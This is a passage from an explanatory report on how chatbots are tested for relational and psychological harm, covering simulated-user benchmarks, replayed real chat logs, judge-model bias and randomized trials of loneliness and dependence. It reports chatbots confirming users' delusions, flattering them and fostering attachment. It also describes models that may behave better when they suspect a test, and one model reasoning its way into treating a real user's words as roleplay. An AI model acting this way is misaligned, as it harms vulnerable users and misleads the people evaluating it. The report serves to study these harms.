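This is 70% when p = 20%, and it stays above 50% for any p below about 48%. The researchers also found that human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply if the previous reply had shown it. The behaviour may build on itself, or some conversations may be more likely to prompt it throughout.

To check whether these behaviours affect people, they then had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a survey of human-likeness, the first version scored 4.0 out of 5 and the second 3.25. People also described the first version more often in words that suit a person. This is good support for the list of behaviours, and few other tests in this section have anything like it. It doesn't show that the simulated conversations resemble real ones, or that seeing a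 chatbot as human-like harms anyone.

### Scripts and live users in tests of delusion

In 2025 newspapers reported on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. The press called this "AI psychosis", a term with no agreed diagnostic definition.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, built a test called psychosis-bench from 16 scripts, each with 12 user messages written by a clinician on the team. Each script has four stages, in which the user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, begins to see patterns, becomes convinced of them, and finally proposes to act. The scripts come in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one and only hinting at them in the other, for example by mentioning a lost job and then asking about tall bridges.

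GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 2 for confirming the delusion, where 0 meant challenging it and 2 meant agreeing or elaborating, and from 0 to 2 for going along with harmful requests. It also recorded whether a reply urged the user to get help. The eight models averaged 0.91 for confirming delusions and 0.69 for going along with harmful requests. They urged the user to get help in 37% of the turns checked for this, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 0.26 for confirming delusions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34. The models did significantly worse when the user hinted rather than speaking openly.

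A fixed script makes the comparison fair, because every model receives the same messages. But the user can't react to the replies, so a scripted Martin would turn down Joe's birthday even after the chatbot had talked him into going.

In Spiral-Bench, also from 2025, the AI researcher Sam Paech used a simulated user that reacts to the tested model's replies. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the model Kimi K2 plays an open-minded "seeker" who trusts easily, in 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 grades every reply on nine criteria, including pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. The Decoder reports that in the first results, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored more than 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

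With a live user, each system has a different conversation. A chatbot that challenges the user early may face a calmer person for the next 15 turns, while one that agrees faces someone increasingly excited. This difference is part of what the tester wants to measure, but it makes comparing how well two chatbots would have handled the same crisis difficult.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which the simulated user writes freely but must do certain things at set turns. Martin, for instance, would have to mention Joe's birthday at turn 3, whatever the chatbot had written. In a small check, repeated runs of the same scenario differed 6.1% of the time in whether they covered the planned events, compared with 18.9% without the fixed points.

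ImpactBench is the broadest of the new tests. It has 809 measures, covering subjects from learning and money to mental health. Each measure has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Running ten models through all of them produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that.

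Readers can infer little about ordinary use from these percentages. The simulated user had instructions to cause the failure and to change tactics if the chatbot deflected, and the project's own experts judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. In a trial on 12 of the measures, however, removing the adversarial instructions reduced failures only from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversations were also only six turns long, too short to cover much beyond Martin's first missed football match.

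### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users. They chose 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In each excerpt, the original chatbot had shown one or more of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm.

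The researchers gave the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Each test used the real log, so the model's new replies never affected what the user wrote. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

| Behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
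|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Relational (such as romantic interest) | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Sycophantic | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

The middle column is the better baseline for judging progress. Moore and colleagues picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly, and because replies vary at random, almost any model would look better in a replay. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. The original app may also have used hidden instructions or memories that the replay lacked.

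GPT-5.4 also discouraged users from harming themselves or others in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original logs. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave few delusional replies (about 13%) but discouraged harm in only 5% of the relevant replies. A tester who measured only delusions would have thought it one of the safest models. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, showed relational behaviour twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

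The chatbot behaved worse when the conversation history was longer. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before the chosen stretch, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each extra 100 messages was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in relational behaviour and 4 points in delusional behaviour, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. This is stronger evidence that length matters than the five-turn results, because the researchers changed the amount of history directly.

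Replay also has limits. The logs came from only eighteen people, one of whom contributed 99 stretches and another only 3. All of them had recognised that something had gone wrong, but a real Martin might never connect his shrinking social life with the chatbot, and so might never send anyone his logs. Since the user's next message never changes, replay can't show whether a better reply would have helped.

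Several of the same researchers had concluded in 2025 that language models could not safely replace mental health providers because the models expressed stigma and responded inappropriately, according to the publications page of SPIRALS, their research group at Stanford. The group now invites people to donate their chat logs, which should eventually make replays less dependent on a few users.

### Users who are too easy to talk to

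Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They collected about 1,000 conversations in which people used a chatbot for one task over several turns, such as applying for a job or asking about their health. They then had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, told only to act as a human user, wrote 659. The simulated users also tended to make fewer grammatical mistakes, reveal more about their lives, express joy more often and give the chatbot much more praise. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

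A real Martin might type "cant be bothered tonight", while a simulated one is more likely to write that he has noticed himself withdrawing from his friends since the move and wonders whether he should be concerned. That makes the right reply almost obvious. When the chatbot suggests ringing Joe, the simulated Martin thanks it for the wonderful idea. The results of psychosis-bench suggest that stating the problem so openly makes the test easier, because the models did worse when they had to infer the danger from hints.

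A more detailed persona doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had three models play both a generic user and a user with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. The persona made all three models wordier and moved their personal disclosures further from those of real users. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words as a generic user and 2,102 with a persona. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real users overall, though it wrote only 90 words and some of its training conversations came from the same collection as the test.

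The tasks in this study were practical, and only 62 of the conversations were about mental health. People who use a chatbot for company may well write and disclose more than people who want help with a CV, so the gap could be smaller in companionship conversations. The published tests don't appear to include the same comparison for companionship.

Developers of other tests did check how realistic their simulated users were, usually by showing people one conversation at a time. Crowdworkers rated the simulated user in AnthroBench 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, a point higher than the chatbots it talked to. Experts rated 81% of a sample of simulated users from ImpactBench as somewhat or very realistic. Liu and colleagues object that this kind of check misses patterns across conversations. For example, it would be unrealistic for a thousand simulated users to all be talkative and grateful,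 even though a single user like that, such as Martin, is believable.

Testers can tell the simulated user to be more difficult. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support, tells the simulated user that it may hesitate, argue, reject suggestions or change the subject, and that "your goal is not to please the AI". This probably helps, but a model that argues because of an instruction may do so at the wrong moments. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) criticises simulated users for following a scenario instead of reacting to how heated the conversation has become.

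### Where the personas come from

The choice of persona can reverse a result. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the eight models on psychosis-bench but poorly on Spiral-Bench. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online investigation by Tim Hua, reports a similar contrast, with Claude doing well with Hua's own personas but poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua had used Grok-4 to play the user, and switching to Kimi K2 didn't seem to make a difference. He suspects that his personas were easier for Claude because they were visibly under stress, after a divorce or the loss of a job, while the simulated users in Spiral-Bench were merely enthusiastic.

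If he is right, a test that uses only distressed personas will pass a chatbot that encourages a cheerful person's delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses matched conversations to vary the user's distress independently of the delusion.

Some testers have clinicians write the personas. For the test in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), practising clinicians used their experience to describe people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health, and developed the criteria for judging the replies. Others start from news stories and lawsuits. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes scenarios modelled on 18 reported cases of harm, including suicide, psychosis and eating disorders. The scenarios produced 157,054 pairs of messages and replies, but all of them derive from those 18 cases. The cases are also unusual, because less dramatic harms, such as quietly losing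 touch with friends, don't make the news.

Clinicians have a similar blind spot, because they mostly meet people who have sought help or whose families have. Martin is a bit of a cliché, the single man who moves to a new city and can't keep up his friendships. A retired widow or a woman at home with a baby might withdraw differently, and the chatbot might answer them differently. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations can turn members of marginalised groups into caricatures. Deng and colleagues' testers had the same concern about personas that sounded like outsiders.

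*SimAI* (2026) uses simulated users based on psychological network models to reduce the cost of having psychologists play vulnerable users. The simulated users found failures similar to those that psychologists had found through role-play. It is not yet known whether the results hold for expert role-play in general or for real users.

### Judges related to the systems they judge

In each of the five main tests, a model that plays the user or judges the replies is also being tested, or comes from the same company as a model being tested.

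| Test | User's messages | Judge | Overlap with the systems under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both under test |
| psychosis-bench | A clinician's scripts | GPT-4o-mini | Three of the eight systems are also OpenAI's |
| Spiral-Bench | Kimi K2 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 is under test |
| DelusionEval | Real chat logs | GPT-5.1 | Several systems are also OpenAI's |
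| ImpactBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Both are under test |

A judge model may favour replies that resemble its own. If a developer has trained a model to validate people's feelings, that model may not mark down a related model for validating Martin's decision to stay at home. GPT-5's high score on Spiral-Bench is suspect because GPT-5 was also the judge.

The evidence so far suggests that broad comparisons stay the same when the grader or the simulated user changes. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, repeated part of Spiral-Bench with two research assistants grading each reply alongside GPT-5. Their main results did not depend on the grader, and the assistants also found that ChatGPT behaved better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues used judges from three companies and found that the ranking of behaviours stayed the same when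 other models played the user.

Individual scores are much less certain. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two assistants' scores for particular behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is an expert, because the same pattern would appear if both assistants' scores contained a lot of random error and GPT-5's contained less. The judging method in DelusionEval matched human labels 78% of the time, which is adequate for comparing 50% with 16% but not 16% with 11%.

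*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes the most closed arrangement, in which Claude both wrote the conversations and judged them. The researchers had it write 30 conversations of 20 messages each: ten in which a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment to a character) develops, ten in which the chatbot only flatters the user, and ten ordinary ones. Claude then read each conversation message by message and voted five times on whether it was parasocial.

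When the researchers required all five votes to flag a conversation, Claude flagged all ten parasocial conversations and none of the others. It also flagged six flattering conversations when they required three votes, and nine flattering and three ordinary ones when they required only one. The perfect result with five votes is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%, because only 20 conversations could have produced a false alarm.

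Claude also recognised the parasocial conversations within the first three messages. In one, the user opened by calling the chatbot the only source they still trusted. Real attachments may occasionally start that way, but Martin's started with a missed football match. Success with users who announce their attachment at once doesn't show that a judge can detect attachment that develops slowly.

### When the model suspects a test

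A chatbot that can tell a test from a real conversation might behave better during the test. Testers can check for this by running the same conversation under two different labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs of such labels, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If Martin's chatbot encourages him to see his friends under the second label but not the first, its good test score doesn't show how it treats customers.

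Researchers can also look for signs in the model's writing that it suspects a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a judge score this awareness from 1 to 7, counting a remark that the scenario seems artificial as a sign of it. This method can't detect a model that changes its behaviour without writing down why.

Long simulated conversations contain many clues that the user isn't real. In one conversation from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to type. ChatGPT responded encouragingly throughout. Real logs can also look odd after researchers anonymise them. Moore and colleagues' software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes including professional titles, which people rarely use in casual chat.

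A model can also go wrong by treating a real person's words as fiction. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that the largest Qwen model wrote before its replies. The model often justified going along with a delusion by classifying the conversation as roleplay or creative writing. In one case, although the user had not been writing a story, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love made it alive.

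### Testing the app that people use

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send messages to the model directly, rather than through the app that ordinary users have. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether this matters. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the ChatGPT website, where assistants copied in the messages by hand.

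GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but by a smaller margin. A company or critic testing through the API could therefore find a model better or worse than it is on the website, and could not tell in advance which. OpenAI presents the API versions as equivalent to the models on the website.

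On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. Both referred the user to help about equally often over a whole conversation, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Martin would therefore be more likely to hear about a helpline from GPT-4o when he is tired after work, and from GPT-5 when he has no friends left. An average over all 20 turns would have hidden this difference in timing. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn.

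Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a legal filing by Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI. In it, the parents claim that the company's system card for GPT-5 revealed inadequate testing for the kind of behaviour that could lead to deaths like their son's.

A model's behaviour can also change from one month to the next while its name stays the same. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in these 14 conversations. In October, the ratio was reversed. Developers can at least notice such changes if they rerun Martin's 40 turns after every update.

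## Measuring what a conversation does to a person

A tester who simulates Martin can find out that a chatbot never encourages him to see his friends, but not whether a real man would have seen them less, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation.

The main argument for involving behavioural scientists is that relational harm is a change in a person, which transcripts don't measure. In an invented example, a company asks 1,000 new users how lonely they are on a scale from 1 to 4. The average is 2.4 when they sign up and 2.2 a month later, so the chatbot seems to help. But people may sign up when they feel unusually lonely, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. If a similar group without the chatbot goes from 2.4 to 2.1, the chatbot's users ended up slightly lonelier than they would have been without it.

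The company also has to decide what to measure. Martin might feel less lonely because he talks to the chatbot every evening, but see nobody. His score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve even though he was spending fewer evenings with friends. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The questionnaire may have high construct validity for loneliness but very little for isolation.

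Small average effects are also invisible without large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 16/d²

people in each. For a difference of 0.1 that is 1,600 people per group. Measuring everyone beforehand brings the number below 600 if the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8. A red team of ten could not notice such an effect, however good its members were at conversation.

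### From judges to users

The best-known call for this expertise, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, addressed a different problem. Developers train AI systems on people's judgements, and people judge badly when they are biased, tired or judging something they don't understand. One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person picks the winner. Whether this leads to true answers depends on how well people judge. Irving and Askell wanted to test that in experiments where people also played the AI systems, so the research could start before better systems existed. When they announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for the work.

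They worried about the person who judges the AI, and hardly at all about what the AI might do to its user. Sloane, in *AI’s social sciences deficit*, argued that technologists should make full use of the social sciences instead of turning to them only for help with ethics, safety or alignment. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to society. Most of the tests in earlier sections belong to the first level, and the trials below belong to the second.

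### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, making nine groups. They registered their research questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

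Questionnaires measured loneliness (from 1 to 4), socialising with people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life (1 to 5). The differences between the groups were small. Compared with text, the engaging voice had regression coefficients of −0.11 for dependence and −0.03 for loneliness. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness (0.03) and slightly less dependence (−0.06). Average dependence after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are already attached to a chatbot.

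These comparisons are weaker because they adjust for how long people used the chatbot. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Because the assigned version affects how long people talk, adjusting for that time partly undoes the random assignment.

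The most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might have led some to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues concede that the holidays or the season could explain the slight average fall in both loneliness and socialising.

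The researchers also had a language model label the chatbot's messages. It found empathy in 47% of text messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It found the chatbot ignoring a user's boundaries in 3% of text messages and 14% of those in the engaging voice. The text version did better on both measures, yet its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than users of the engaging voice. These differences in outcome are tiny, and voice and text differ in many ways, so the result is not evidence that empathy is bad for people. But it suggests that red-teamers who rank chatbots by their replies may get a different order than if they ranked them by their effects on users.

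### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied one trait and kept the rest of the chatbot as constant as they could. The trait was "relationship-seeking": joking, claiming feelings, confiding in the user and taking a personal interest. They could have asked for it in hidden instructions, but a user can talk a chatbot out of those. Instead they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. From pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers learned a list v, and added a multiple of it to the model's own numbers h at one stage of the calculation:

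h′ = h + λv

The chatbot is warmest in the trial at λ = 1 and cold and formal at λ = −1. In preliminary tests, a steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale when users asked it to change its manner. Two models given only instructions, without steering, changed by about four points when asked to be less friendly.

The trial had 2,026 British adults, representative of the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Each was randomly assigned to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations finished. The table compares the warm doses with the cold ones.

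| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
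| Emotional health | −0.02 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.05 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm chatbot's lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in all groups, and a little faster with warmer chatbots, mostly in the final week. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. About one more person showed this pattern for every 20 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, which the researchers call a "number needed to harm" of about 20.

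That name is too strong. Their measure of wanting is a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Someone might agree with it because they are growing attached to the AI, or because a pleasant, paid routine is about to end (93% said they had enjoyed the study). The pattern can also occur without any damage to a person's life, and the trial found no such damage from warmth.

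The researchers checked the statement against behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Their sadness averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left. The statement therefore captures something that affects what people do, which is decent evidence that it measures attachment but much weaker evidence that it measures dependence. People with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

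The trial also cannot fully separate warmth from flattery, because the model's score on a standard test of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. This range of λ is slightly wider than the one participants encountered.

People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one session. The emotional group fared no differently from these people, while the political group fared better. The emotional group therefore seems more likely to have missed a benefit than to have been harmed, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

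The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly to a warm chatbot discussing emotional subjects, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This should lower confidence in the idea, held by many writers on companion chatbots, that lonely people are especially sensitive to warmth. It doesn't rule the idea out, because even 2,000 people is a small sample for comparing groups in this way.

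Trials like these can be criticised as too slow for products that change every few months. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025 and published in December.

But the results of a trial of a trait stay useful longer than those of a trial of a product. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models for relationship-seeking and estimated that the median model of 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.27. Most effects on attachment peaked near λ = 0.5. A developer could score a new model within a day and use the curve from the trial to estimate its likely effects, much as a doctor measures blood pressure because long trials have linked it to strokes. This works only if the curve holds for other models. So far it comes only from Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading chatbots, and someone would have to repeat the slow trial occasionally to check.

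### Taking the chatbot away

Neither month-long trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than among the other participants. The two-week group also met more people face to face and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the others. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the researchers had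 excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, who probably included those most attached to it.

This trial is important because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some of those who gave it up wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have typed. If the effect is real, part of it comes from conversations people didn't have with each other because a chatbot gave them a good answer. A judge couldn't find that failure by reading a transcript, because the transcript contains no bad reply.

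Results for companion chatbots are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. By the formula above, though, a trial with groups of about 90 can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations, four times the difference Zhao and colleagues found.

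Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through reduced contact with people. But participants had not been assigned to use the app, only 439 answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for dropouts relies on assumptions about the other 743.

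### Beliefs that feed on themselves

Averages can hide rare cases of serious harm. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how a chatbot might worsen a delusion. Two of them had seen similar cases in their psychiatric practice.

Suppose a woman's colleagues are planning her birthday and go quiet when she walks into a meeting. She suspects that they are plotting against her, and tells a chatbot what happened. During training, people rated the chatbot's replies, and people tend to prefer replies that confirm what they already think, so it tells her that her instincts are probably right. She takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider, although the chatbot is largely repeating her own opinion more fluently. She sounds more certain in her next message, and so does the chatbot in its reply, because it bases each reply on the whole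 conversation. She starts to avoid her colleagues, who could have told her why they went quiet.

A little arithmetic shows why the same chatbot might be harmless to one person and disastrous for another. Suppose that each point of extra suspicion in the user adds 0.6 points to the chatbot's agreement, and each point of agreement adds 0.5 to her suspicion. An initial rise of 1 point comes back as 0.3, then 0.09, and so on, for a total of

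1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4

For someone who reacts three times as strongly to agreement, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 1.5) = 10. These numbers are invented, and real beliefs won't follow such a simple rule. But if the mechanism is anything like this, we would learn almost nothing about the people most at risk from a test with average users.

Dohnány and colleagues tried out the idea in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. GPT-4o-mini played both the user, with varying degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot, with one of six personalities ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. This shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid partner, but the researchers accept that it can't show how a person would respond.

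A real test requires human participants. Researchers could recruit healthy volunteers with a mild suspicion, such as that a landlord is overcharging them, and randomly give them a chatbot that agrees or one that gently asks for evidence. After every reply, they would measure how sure the volunteer was and how strongly the chatbot had agreed. In half of each group, the chatbot would not see earlier messages, which would break the feedback loop on its side. If the agreeable chatbot changed minds just as much without the history, the cause would be ordinary persuasion rather than a feedback loop. No ethics committee should let anyone give an agreeable chatbot to people with psychosis, but researchers could add a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of such users and compare how the two groups fare.

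Dohnány and colleagues expect people to trust a chatbot more as they come to see it as a companion with feelings. This part of their theory already looks doubtful, because in a study they cite, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. But the study used general-knowledge questions, so attachment may still matter for more personal beliefs.

The title has also drawn criticism. In a *folie à deux*, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the chatbot is not psychotic. It adds that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most people in the reported cases were suffering from. Dohnány and colleagues themselves call much of their account speculative.

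### Clinicians as judges

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors. The company estimated how many users show signs of trouble in a given week and had two kinds of judge grade replies to difficult conversations.

| Area | Weekly users with signs of it | Fall in undesired replies, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies following the guidelines, August GPT-5 to new GPT-5 (automated) |
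|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, so 0.15% would be about a million people. The estimates are fragile, as OpenAI says. If its detection system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, those errors would amount to about 0.1% of all users, which is two-thirds of the 0.15% estimate and more than the entire 0.07% estimate.

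To grade replies, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like in each area, and outside clinicians reviewed the guides. Psychiatrists and psychologists then judged more than 1,800 replies from the old and new models. The conversations were deliberately hard. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new automated tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

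The automated grader recorded a bigger improvement than the clinicians did. For emotional reliance, for example, its failure count fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while the clinicians found a drop of 42%. The comparisons involve different older models and perhaps different conversations, which may explain the gap. But OpenAI also used its guides to train the model, so the automated grader was measuring how well the model had learned what it was trained to do, which makes the clinicians' figures more believable.

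Clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of replies. That sounds reassuring, but two people who both approve of most replies will often agree by luck. Suppose two clinicians each accept 70% of 200 replies and agree on 75% of them. By chance alone, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Their kappa, the measure that Ganguli and colleagues used, is therefore

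κ = (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

In this example, both clinicians accept 115 replies, both reject 35, and they disagree on 50. Of the 60 replies that one clinician rejects, the other accepts 25, so the pair is least reliable about the bad replies that a tester is looking for. If each accepted 85% of replies, the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.02. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but reports neither a kappa nor the share of replies they accepted, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement was due to chance.

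Clinicians can have relevant expertise and still disagree about a reply, which is a reason to ask several of them about each one and to publish how often they differ. Their disagreement matters less in a trial, because the loneliness score comes from the user and doesn't depend on experts agreeing about the transcript.

OpenAI's figures all describe replies. The company estimates that replies breaking its guidelines on emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real use, but it does not report whether users became less reliant. Only OpenAI could easily find out, because it can see whether people who used to talk until three in the morning have stopped. Outside researchers can partly make up for not having this data by using a model that anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did, or by asking participants to share their usage records, as Zhao and colleagues did. Neither approach helps with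 rare crises, which only a company with hundreds of millions of users sees in any number. OpenAI later said that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, and it has so far limited that work to self-harm and harm to others.

### Comfort and paternalism

Researchers who measure only loneliness and dependence will miss much of what people get from a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues cite users who report feeling happier, gaining insight without being judged and having fewer suicidal thoughts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation more than a cold one did, although the advantage faded over the month. A man who can't leave his house may reasonably value half an hour of better mood each evening, even if his social health score stays the same.

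Protecting a heavy user could also make things worse. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to see other people. Their results give some reason to doubt this approach, because among heavy users the detached neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. A widow who talks to a chatbot most in her worst month would find it becoming more distant during that month.

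OpenAI teaches ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when someone prefers talking to AI. Many users would benefit from that, but some would feel lectured. Behavioural scientists can estimate how many people each reply helps or harms, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether an adult may choose comfort over time with other people. The company could limit the paternalism by asking users at the start what they want from the chatbot, and later whether they are getting it. Martin might say that he wants to sleep better and keep up with Joe and Priya, and the company could then judge the chatbot by his aims instead of the company's own.

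### Which tasks need this expertise

Much of the testing does not need a behavioural scientist. A programmer can check whether a chatbot gives out a working crisis number or admits to being a machine, and a security tester is better suited to finding jailbreaks. Once someone has written good criteria, a model can apply them to thousands of conversations.

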